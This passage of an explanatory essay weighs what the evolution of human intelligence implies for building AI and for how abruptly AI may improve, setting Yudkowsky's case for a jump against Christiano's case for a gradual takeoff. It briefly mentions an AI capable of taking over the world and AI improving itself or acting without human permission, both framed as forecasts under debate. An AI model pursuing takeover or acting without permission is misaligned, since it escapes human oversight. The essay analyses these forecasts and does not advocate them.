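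With more extreme hypotheses, SIA can overwhelm other evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's pair of cases, it favours easy evolution by a factor of 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. Even if biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA would still be practically certain that the hard case was false. Our late arrival and the lack of any sign of aliens weaken this conclusion a little, since very easy evolution should have produced older civilisations, perhaps including some we could see. But SIA can still fit the lack of visible aliens, because it favours explanations in which civilisations are common and never travel far.

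Many people distrust SIA because it settles a question about biology with so little biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SSA avoids that result, but its answers depend on the choice of reference class. For example, in God's Coin Toss, if the class contains only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads. Until philosophers resolve such problems, it seems safer to look for evidence that matters under either rule.

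### Clever animals outside our ancestry

If observers could exist without a trait, finding it on their planet is evidence about how likely it was to evolve. Shulman contrasts intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use to locate things by their echoes. Any civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, but it could easily find no sonar. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them. Since Earth has sonar, the second hypothesis becomes 100 times as likely as the first.

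The problem-solving of crows, octopuses and elephants is useful evidence about how hard such abilities are to evolve, because humans could have evolved on a planet without any of these animals. But our own ancestors must have passed through every stage that human-level cognition requires, however improbable each one was.

Suppose that each of 100 lineages has the same chance of evolving crow-level problem-solving. We leave out our own, since it had to evolve this ability. If the chance is 1 in 100, at least two of the other 99 will evolve it about 26% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, this will happen only about once in 20,000 times. Finding two such lineages therefore favours the higher chance by more than 5,000 to 1, whereas our own single origin favoured the lower chance by 1.7 to 1.

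Clever animals evolved in several lineages, but those lineages shared ancestors, so they are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than fully independent cases would be. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm, but it already had nerve cells. It may also have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible later, just as opsins made eyes possible. If that feature was a fluke, every clever animal today benefits from the same luck. All of them also live on a planet whose geology and distance from the Sun may be unusually favourable.

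It is also unclear whether these animals' abilities could develop into ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare such abilities to those of chess programs, which can beat people at chess but do not easily adapt to anything else. A crow's brain may likewise solve problems in a way that evolution could not readily extend to language or cumulative culture.

This leaves Shulman with three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. Or the worm's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, in which case the improbable event happened more than half a billion years ago. Or there may be a hard step between the abilities of a crow or a monkey and those of a human. The clever animals make a hard step between the worm and a crow unlikely, but they provide no direct evidence about the change from an ape's mind to a human one.

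## What the pattern suggests about how to build AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argue that if natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, engineers who can plan should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom quote Chalmers's version, which assumes that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means and that, if evolution can do this, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

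Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. A single example, the human brain, likewise proves that matter can produce human-level cognition, but a possible design can still be very hard to find. Flight evolved several times, so an inventor in 1900 had some reason to think there was more than one way to achieve it. Moravec also pointed to several examples of evolved intelligence, but the nonhuman ones don't reach human-level cognition.

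### Two versions of the argument

The argument from problem difficulty holds that if a process without foresight found a design for human intelligence, such designs can't be extremely rare or well hidden, so engineers should be able to find one by whatever method suits them. This assumes that a problem evolution could solve is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this assumption has to come from outside evolution, for example from the record of AI research. They add that anyone confident enough in engineers to think they could solve even problems that blind selection can't solve doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

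An evolutionary algorithm makes many slightly different copies of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process. With enough rounds, engineers might produce intelligence without understanding it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms rests on the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, in a few years, as much selection as it took to produce us.

Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. An observation selection effect makes this assumption difficult to check. If evolution produces such intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, engineers who copied its method might have to simulate a trillion planets.

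### The cost of replaying evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They left out earlier evolution because computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

One estimate starts with the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ in total. Adding other animals raises the total to about 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect it, since fewer than 10 million people were alive at any one time before farming, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

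To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to simulate those 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time, which takes as much computation as simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The number of operations, such as additions or multiplications, then depends on how detailed the simulation is.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the replay |
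|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simplified together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a slip, because the same inputs give 10³⁴. Either way, the replay was far out of reach in 2012. The most powerful supercomputer they knew of, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would raise 10¹⁶ only to about 10³¹.

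The estimate could be much too high, because most of those neurons belonged to insects that were under little selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think a better-designed search could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they found no good basis for choosing between these figures. The estimate also leaves out bodies and surroundings, which would take more computation to simulate. Engineers could use real robots instead, but robots operate in real time, so the important stages might take millions of years.

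### How much computing AI actually needed

Published figures for AI training usually give the total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give a speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year replay at 10³¹ operations per second would need about 3 × 10³⁸ operations in total. At 10⁴⁴ operations per second, it would need about 3 × 10⁵¹.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer figure from the New York Times of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

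The Astra figure is plausible given the hardware. OpenAI's president said the company trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁷ operations in just under four months. When Epoch AI has to infer training totals from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size hardly matter here, because even the smallest replay would take about 300 billion times as many operations as Astra's training, or 300 trillion times with the corrected lower figure.

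Today's hardware could not run the replay either. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 70,000 times the speed of the K computer, although AI chips reach such speeds by using less precise arithmetic. The data centre would still have to be more than 10 billion times faster to meet even the 10³¹ figure.

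The hardware premise is therefore still false, but engineers built capable systems without needing it to be true. Their success supports the argument from problem difficulty by supplying the outside evidence it needed. It also shows that useful AI never required as much computation as replaying evolution, which is a very wasteful method.

A human lifetime is a closer comparison. Using the costs in the table, simulating 86 billion neurons for 20 years would take about 5 × 10²² operations with very simple neurons and 7 × 10²⁵ with electrically realistic ones. Astra's training used more than either. Branwen, a writer on AI, recalls in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024) that Moravec and others expected AI to succeed once computers matched the power of a single brain, because researchers could then discover the right algorithms. Branwen dismissed this as "magical thinking" but changed his mind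 after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020.

Modern training needs less search than natural selection partly because it gets more information from each trial. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates which way to adjust each adjustable number in the network slightly to reduce the error. Natural selection has no equivalent calculation. An animal carries many mutations at once, and its number of offspring is weak evidence of which ones helped.

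In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) argued that researchers were neglecting evolution. A child learns a great deal in a few years, but with a genome that took nearly four billion years to evolve. Hannun wanted more work on programs that evolve their own learning methods, but conceded that evolutionary algorithms had so far brought only limited improvements to machine learning. The large language models of the following years still relied mainly on designs that people chose.

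### The head start from human culture

The training totals leave out most of the work that made the systems possible. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this material to "the whole world as projected by people onto text" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). Evolution had already produced the brains of the people who wrote this text, and many generations had accumulated the knowledge it contains.

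Language models did not have the start-up problem of cumulative culture because their training begins with a vast library of human writing. Their success is therefore poor evidence that the same abilities were easy to evolve from nothing.

The head start that AI gets from human writing is less of an objection to the forecast about AI, because engineers already have that writing. They only need to build human-level AI in a world that already contains human culture. Relying on this head start would become a serious obstacle if learning from text could not take a system beyond what people have already written.

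The totals also omit failed experiments. Branwen says that research papers make discoveries look tidy and leave out much of the trial and error. Patel cites public estimates that companies such as OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. But even if all the research behind Astra took a thousand times as much computing as its final training run, the smallest replay of evolution would still take 300 million times more.

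### What a designer can do that selection cannot

Engineers also have several advantages over natural selection:

- They can reward the ability they want, whereas much of natural selection's effect goes into unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites.
- They can arrange tasks in order of difficulty, so that a system always has a next step within reach. Nature may offer no useful problem between one that an animal can already solve and one far beyond it.
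- They can largely ignore the energy limits that constrain a brain. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the largest data centre at about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for some 55 million human brains at 20 watts each. The electricity is expensive, but no child goes hungry because of it.
- They can keep a change that does not pay yet. Crossing the fitness valley in the earlier example took about 100 billion generations. A breeder who protected the first of the two mutations until every animal had it would need only about 5,000 generations to get it and another 5,000 or so to get the second, plus the time to breed it into the population.
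- They can copy a finding into every system. Mutations mostly stay within a species, but a better training method can spread to any company that learns of it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe this last difference as a tangling of lineages, because AI developers borrow improvements from one another. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, since they have some idea of what a change will do. The philosophers make these points while disputing a claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They compare AI development to dog breeding, where the outcome depends on what the breeder wants, but they warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

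How much these advantages help depends on why human-level cognition evolved only once. If the main reason was that animals with better minds seldom had more offspring, its rarity is weak evidence of how hard it is to build. Branwen favours this explanation. He argues that an animal in a stable environment does better with behaviour built in by its genes, which works from birth, than with a learning system that uses a lot of resources, is slow and makes mistakes. An engineer can accept those drawbacks, train a system once and copy the result. High energy needs, the start-up problem and pre-emption may also have held evolution back, but engineers can mostly avoid them.

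The advantages would help less if human-level cognition evolved only once mainly because workable designs are extremely scarce. Engineers would also have to find one of those designs, and even a well-organised search could fail. We can't tell from the contrast between eyes and minds which reason is right, so the contrast alone supports neither confidence nor pessimism about AI.

Rewarding an ability directly can also go wrong if the reward measures something slightly different. Sutskever suspects that AI companies, often without meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. He compares the resulting systems to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, because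 the first student's skill may not extend beyond the contests.

### Are old skills harder to build than new ones?

Moravec also argued that the oldest human abilities would be the hardest to engineer. In the 1980s he observed that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for a much shorter time. Seeing feels easier to us than algebra because we inherit elaborate machinery for it.

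If he was right, machines should master recent skills first. Mathematics fits this prediction. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that in May 2026 an AI system solved a problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. A single solution does not measure general ability, but it is far beyond what most people could do. In 2025, Patel had already judged AI models better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding.

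Coding also fits the pattern, with reservations. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He found it hard to understand how a model that does so well on difficult tests could do this. A model can evidently be very skilled at a recent task and still make mistakes that a competent person would not make.

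Movement still seemed hard to engineer in 2025. Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that teaching a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does "seems very out of reach". This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured result, and robotics may have improved since.

Vision fits less well. If skills that evolved earlier are harder to build, seeing should be among the hardest, because trilobites had elaborate eyes more than 500 million years before *Homo sapiens* existed. Yet AlexNet, one of the programs that convinced Branwen to take neural networks seriously, recognised objects in photographs in 2012, long before computers were good at advanced mathematics. It needed only two graphics chips, according to Sutskever, who helped create it.

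Recognising objects is only part of seeing, and progress in other visual tasks is harder to judge. By 2025 Google DeepMind's Veo 3 could generate video, and Epoch AI thinks training it probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. But it notes that video generators have no standard tests, so developers often judge them by which results people prefer. Generating a convincing video also doesn't show that a system could navigate a cluttered room.

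The amount of training data may explain these results better than how long ago the skills evolved. People write down mathematics and computer code, and a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The internet also contains enormous numbers of photographs. Nobody has made a comparable record of the forces in people's fingers as they tie a shoelace. Both explanations fit mathematics and movement, but the early success of image recognition and the dexterity of robots trained extensively in simulation favour the one based on data. Moravec's claim still helps explain why a child needs so little practice to see and move well.

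### What Sutskever thinks people inherit

Sutskever used the age of human skills to ask why people learn from so much less data than AI models do. By the age of 15, a person has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on and knows much less, but Sutskever thinks the person understands what they know more deeply. One possible explanation is that evolution gave newborns' brains useful assumptions about the world, which AI researchers call a prior.

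Sutskever thinks there is a strong case for this with vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about 10 hours, but their visual system was ready long before. Sutskever believes he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. Our ancestors also needed to move well for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have inherited an excellent prior for movement.

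Inheritance explains skill at mathematics and coding much less well, because both are too recent for natural selection to have prepared us for them. Sutskever concludes that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they must have a better general method of learning. He regards people as proof that such a method exists and thinks engineers can probably reproduce it, though he declined to describe his ideas for doing so.

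Patel objected that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding. Sutskever replied that he meant the ability to learn, not the level a system eventually reaches. His argument is compatible with Moravec's claim, because a machine could become excellent at mathematics sooner than at walking and still need far more examples than a student does.

A second objection is that recent skills can use old abilities. Chimpanzees can compare quantities, so some sense of number probably existed before arithmetic. Mathematics may build on inherited abilities, much as new eyes built on existing opsins. Sutskever himself describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that people evolved emotions that help them judge how well they are doing.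 If so, these inherited emotions could also help somebody learn to program.

Language is a weaker example for Sutskever than mathematics or coding, because it is old enough for natural selection to have adapted us to it. He seems to accept this, since he puts more weight on the other two. Culture also makes mathematics easier to learn, because generations of teachers and mathematicians have developed notation and exercises that suit human minds. AI models train on the same textbooks, but these were written for readers who can already see, handle objects and ask questions.

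Sutskever acknowledges that matching human learning could be harder if individual neurons do much more computing than researchers estimate. In that case, some of humans' apparent efficiency at learning would come from better hardware rather than a better method.

Branwen doubts that a general method exists. He thinks a brain learns a vast number of small solutions to particular problems and recombines them, and a more intelligent brain just has more computing power to search for solutions. If he is right, engineers can keep improving AI by adding computing power and a wider range of problems. On Sutskever's view, they would gain less from that approach and would need to discover how people learn so much from so few examples.

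## Whether AI should be expected to jump as humans did

If engineers discovered how people learn so much from so few examples, AI might improve suddenly. Some researchers expect such a jump because they think our species made one. After millions of years of stone tools, humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years. The takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers disagree about how abrupt it would be.

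### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

The two sides argue most directly in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied line by line to an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can have added only a modest number of genes to the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line, and that the existing genes had already worked for the things apes do. Yet humans could master metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had practised. He infers that in some places in the space of possible minds, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side."

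He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He thinks people are wrong to expect a design with most of the parts to produce most of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

He uses a nuclear chain reaction to show how a tiny change in a cause can transform the result. Suppose every 1,000 neutrons in a pile of uranium lead to 999 in the next round. After 10,000 rounds, only about one neutron remains for every 22,000 at the start. If every 1,000 lead to 1,001 instead, each starting neutron becomes about 22,000 over the same number of rounds. Transmission fidelity has a similar threshold, below which skills die out and above which they spread.

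Yudkowsky expects some AI system to cross such a point. Its developers could then give it 100 times as much hardware, which no ape could acquire, or have it work on designing its successor. Christiano pointed out that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the gap could be a month or even an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years, almost no time by evolution's standards, to go from poor tools for thought to building AI.

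### Brain growth and rising returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had earlier looked for evidence in hominin brain size. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would shrink the brain and put the saved energy to another use. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better brain design made extra brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

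Whether the inference works depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the earlier formula for the best brain size, let *a* stand for how efficiently each unit of brain works, so that a brain of size *x* does the work of *ax* units. The benefit becomes

*b* ln(*ax*) = *b* ln(*a*) + *b* ln(*x*)

Suppose a brain of size *x* and efficiency *a* raises fitness by *b* log(*ax*) and reduces it by *cx*. A higher *a* then raises fitness, but the best size is still *b*/*c*. If the benefit is instead *b*√(*ax*), the best size is *a*(*b*/2*c*)², so a brain that is three times as efficient should also be three times as large. If returns diminish faster than the logarithm, a more efficient brain should be smaller. The growth of hominin brains is therefore evidence against returns diminishing that fast, provided that better design caused the growth.

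A richer diet or help with feeding children would have produced the same growth by lowering *c*, and a growing stock of shared knowledge would have done so by raising *b*, without any change in how the brain works. Yudkowsky himself says that we can infer very little from brain growth about how large the returns were.

He also considers the pace of change. By his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million, so later improvements did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. But selection for intelligence probably grew stronger, which would mean more selection in the shorter interval. He therefore does not firmly conclude that each new mutation brought a bigger gain than the last.

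Yudkowsky also treats the single origin of human-level cognition as evidence against the idea that each advance in thinking was harder than the one before. If it had been, other species should have been catching up with humans. Chimpanzees, for instance, should have had time to evolve a simple protolanguage while humans were evolving complex grammar. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the others. This argument assumes that other species had started on the same path as humans, but the start-up problem could have kept them from starting, however hard the later advances were.

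### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the essay Yudkowsky was answering, Christiano argues that we can learn little about intelligence from the human jump because natural selection was not selecting for what humans became good at. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on making technology, doing science or building up culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at all three but that selection did not favour. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

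Selection can also begin to favour abilities it had not favoured before. This happened once hominins depended on tools and on learning from each other, and those abilities improved quickly. Christiano adds that culture mainly benefits groups, while selection acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a more general mind is more useful, they will try to build one early, even if it is slow or expensive. The first general systems should then be weaker than humans and improve through many intermediate versions. Christiano also argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker system and made enormous profits.

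Even a "slow" AI takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever sustained. Ngo points out that Christiano's forecast is still much faster than any mainstream view.

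Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had shown only that AI might follow a different path from evolution, and had then assumed that the path would be smooth. A small change could still have wide effects in AI, even though evolution selected for different things. He accepted that the first general AI could well be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But it need not be weak overall, because it might also have abilities no early hominin had, such as superhuman skill in any subject with a lot of training data.

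### Did evolution overlook culture?

Ngo split Christiano's argument into two questions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He then compared three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimated the chance that each was the most important.

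| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| These skills are of little use without near-human reasoning and social skills | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Selection did not directly favour these skills | 45% | Progress should be smoother |
| These skills are too complex to evolve without the other abilities | 15% | A jump is more likely |

Ngo based the 40% partly on the idea that culture becomes much more useful once better reasoning and social skills reduce copying errors. The 45% explanation fits Christiano's argument best, and the need for listeners who understand and trust a speaker supports it. But Ngo was puzzled that chimpanzees evolved other helpful behaviour, perhaps starting among relatives, but not even a simple culture. He called all these figures very rough, and together they barely favour either side.

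Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that followed that slightly more culture might not have helped a monkey have more young than its neighbours, so selection for reproduction had not missed anything. He compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of the mathematics she already knows. Her skill at algebra jumps only because she had not been trying to learn it before. Ngo answered that culture eventually helps reproduction so much that one could just as well say evolution had optimised badly for reproduction.

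The difference matters for forecasting. If evolution searched poorly, human developers might too, and they could miss something important for years. But if evolution was selecting for something else, even clumsy developers should make steady progress as long as they keep choosing the more useful system. The start-up problem supports Shah's view, because it suggests that the first animals able to copy complex skills may have left fewer offspring.

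Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what would happen if somebody bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress toward a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to reach one much more gradually than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting a jump like ours.

Ngo gives several reasons why developers might miss something even if Shah is right about evolution. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. Engineers leave most of the detailed design of a modern AI to an automatic training process they do not fully understand, and they may end up rewarding something slightly different from the ability they want. If a good idea arrives late, when computers are much faster, it could also produce a much larger jump than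 it would have earlier.

Ngo also mentions a reason to expect smooth progress. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, so an ability may be worthless until several others are in place. An AI can be valuable despite large gaps in its abilities, because people who work with it can fill them.

### What each lifetime used to lose

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a more specific explanation of the human jump. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry over, and selection changes them slightly in each generation. Human culture allowed some of the learning to survive.

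Pope illustrated the size of the effect with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one in that time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning passes to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, individual brains improved gradually, and the jump came when what they learned began to pass to the next generation.

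Pope argues that AI developers never had this waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model on data that people have already collected, rather than training billions of small systems, deleting them all and making one slight change to the design. He therefore sees no similar gain for AI from keeping learning that was previously lost. He still thinks AI could improve quickly if it starts doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects a less abrupt change than culture brought to humans.

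The calculation is only an illustration, because one adjustment in a brain and one generation of selection are not comparable units, and the one part in 10,000 is a guess. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, raised a deeper objection by asking why animals did not pass on more of their learning if doing so would have been so valuable. They already had many ways to pass on what they had gained, including teaching by parents, chemical signals before birth and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it, and which could help monkeys imitate.

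Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have come when ideas and practices began to spread and evolve by themselves. Cultural evolution could then produce the use of fire, trade and better ways to communicate without waiting for genes to change. The start of this process might have depended on some particular discovery rather than on how much a parent could teach a child. Kulveit offers this only as a possibility. He argues that Pope's conclusion requires us to understand what caused the human jump, and we don't.

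The bumblebee and chimpanzee experiments support part of Kulveit's objection, because they suggest that learning was never completely lost at death. But neither species is known to have kept improving its copied skills over generations. Pope's argument is stronger if what was new in humans was accumulating improvements rather than passing on skills.

Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes so little. In 2023, GPT-4 did not carry what a user taught it in one conversation into the next. If developers found a reliable way for every running copy of a model to keep what it learns and share it with the others, AI might make a gain much like the one Pope describes.

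Yudkowsky anticipated the idea of a one-time gain from shared knowledge ten years before Pope's essay. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed a threshold in sharing knowledge, but not that they had already gained all the benefits of sharing it. The printing press brought large benefits long after speech and writing, which suggests that better sharing can bring large gains more than once. People still cannot transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, whereas an AI can copy itself thousands of times.

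### Larger brains and larger models

The same history has encouraged people who expect AI to keep improving with larger models, more data and more computing power. Shulman told Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that much of what distinguishes humans could come from putting more resources into the same kind of brain. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is like using a larger model, and our childhoods are longer, which is like training it for longer.

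Early death makes a long childhood a poor strategy for most small animals, but it does not limit AI in the same way. Shulman points out that an animal's chance of surviving its education falls exponentially as the education gets longer, while the cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to its length. He adds that under the rules AI companies use to balance a model's size against its training data, a human-sized brain would get millions of years of education.

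The biological part of this case relies on neuron counts such as those Herculano-Houzel (2012) discusses in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*. But *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* warns that common ways of comparing humans with other primates can mislead. One such comparison found the human brain only 10% heavier than expected for a primate of our body weight. It treated each species as independent evidence, although closely related species are similar partly because they inherited the same traits from shared ancestors.

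Humans' scaled-up brains also do not prove that scale alone was enough to produce human-level cognition. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, because selection can change an organ's size quickly and would have needed much less time if size were enough. Among living people, brain size is only weakly related to cognitive ability. Based on that relationship, Shulman estimates that doubling a person's brain size would raise their ability by about two standard deviations, or 30 points on a typical IQ scale. That gain is large, but much smaller than the difference between an ape and a human.

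Branwen reached a similar belief in scale mainly from evidence about AI. When Patel mentioned the growth of primate brains as one of several signs of a general theory of intelligence, Branwen answered with the success of larger AI models. He had treated GPT-3 as the crucial test because it was far larger than GPT-2 and was not built for a single narrow task. If scale did not matter much, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive.

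AI progress can look abrupt even if scaling produces steady returns, because scale can grow quickly. In 2023 Shulman cited estimates that spending on the largest training runs doubled every six months, hardware efficiency every two years and the efficiency of training methods in under a year. Together these would multiply effective computing power at least elevenfold a year. At that rate it would triple in less than six months, whereas hominin brains took three million years to triple in size.

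### What measured progress shows

GPT-6 Astra used roughly fifty times as much training computation as GPT-4, or between three and four triplings. If the path to human-level AI contains a jump like the one Yudkowsky describes, one of those triplings might have produced it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, has no such jump so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the best score at 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (Astra). The rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024, to about 15 points a year, and has stayed close to that since. This fits Christiano's view, although combining many tests tends to smooth out a sudden gain in any one of them.

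The research organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It also reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. METR later revised its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

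This is rapid growth, but it came through a long series of increasingly capable systems, as Christiano expected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether the horizon stayed on its earlier path or rose far above it.

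The strongest evidence for abrupt progress comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at its release (*ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). It later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 63% on the standard version for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

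AI went from almost total failure to majority success in about six months on a test meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. Yudkowsky can cite this as evidence of a jump, but gradual improvement can also produce a sudden rise in test scores. Suppose a puzzle requires 50 correct moves in a row. A player who gets each move right 90% of the time solves it in 0.5% of attempts. At 98% the success rate is 36%, and at 99% it is 61%. The real test is scored in a more complicated way, but its lowest scores could also hide progress that had been going on for some time.

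Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context as it works. Changing the harness made a very large difference even though the model was the same. That fits Yudkowsky's view that a small addition can release a lot of ability. It also fits Pope's emphasis on keeping what has been learned, and Christiano can reply that developers were already looking for such additions because they are useful.

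Current AI may be the strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's position. In 2021 he described AI systems as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality" and said that nobody had seen anything between them and humans. By 2026, AI could solve a mathematical problem that had defeated experts but still performed unevenly at other work. Systems in between have therefore existed and been useful for several years, whereas the chimpanzee example suggested that a mind slightly short of the human kind would have almost no effect.

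Smooth progress so far is compatible with a later jump. Yudkowsky expected the largest change only when AI can improve itself effectively or act without human permission, and he predicted that world output would stay on its usual trend until then. Christiano's test also remains open, because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. A four-year doubling before any one-year doubling would clearly support Christiano, while a one-year doubling that came first would clearly support Yudkowsky.
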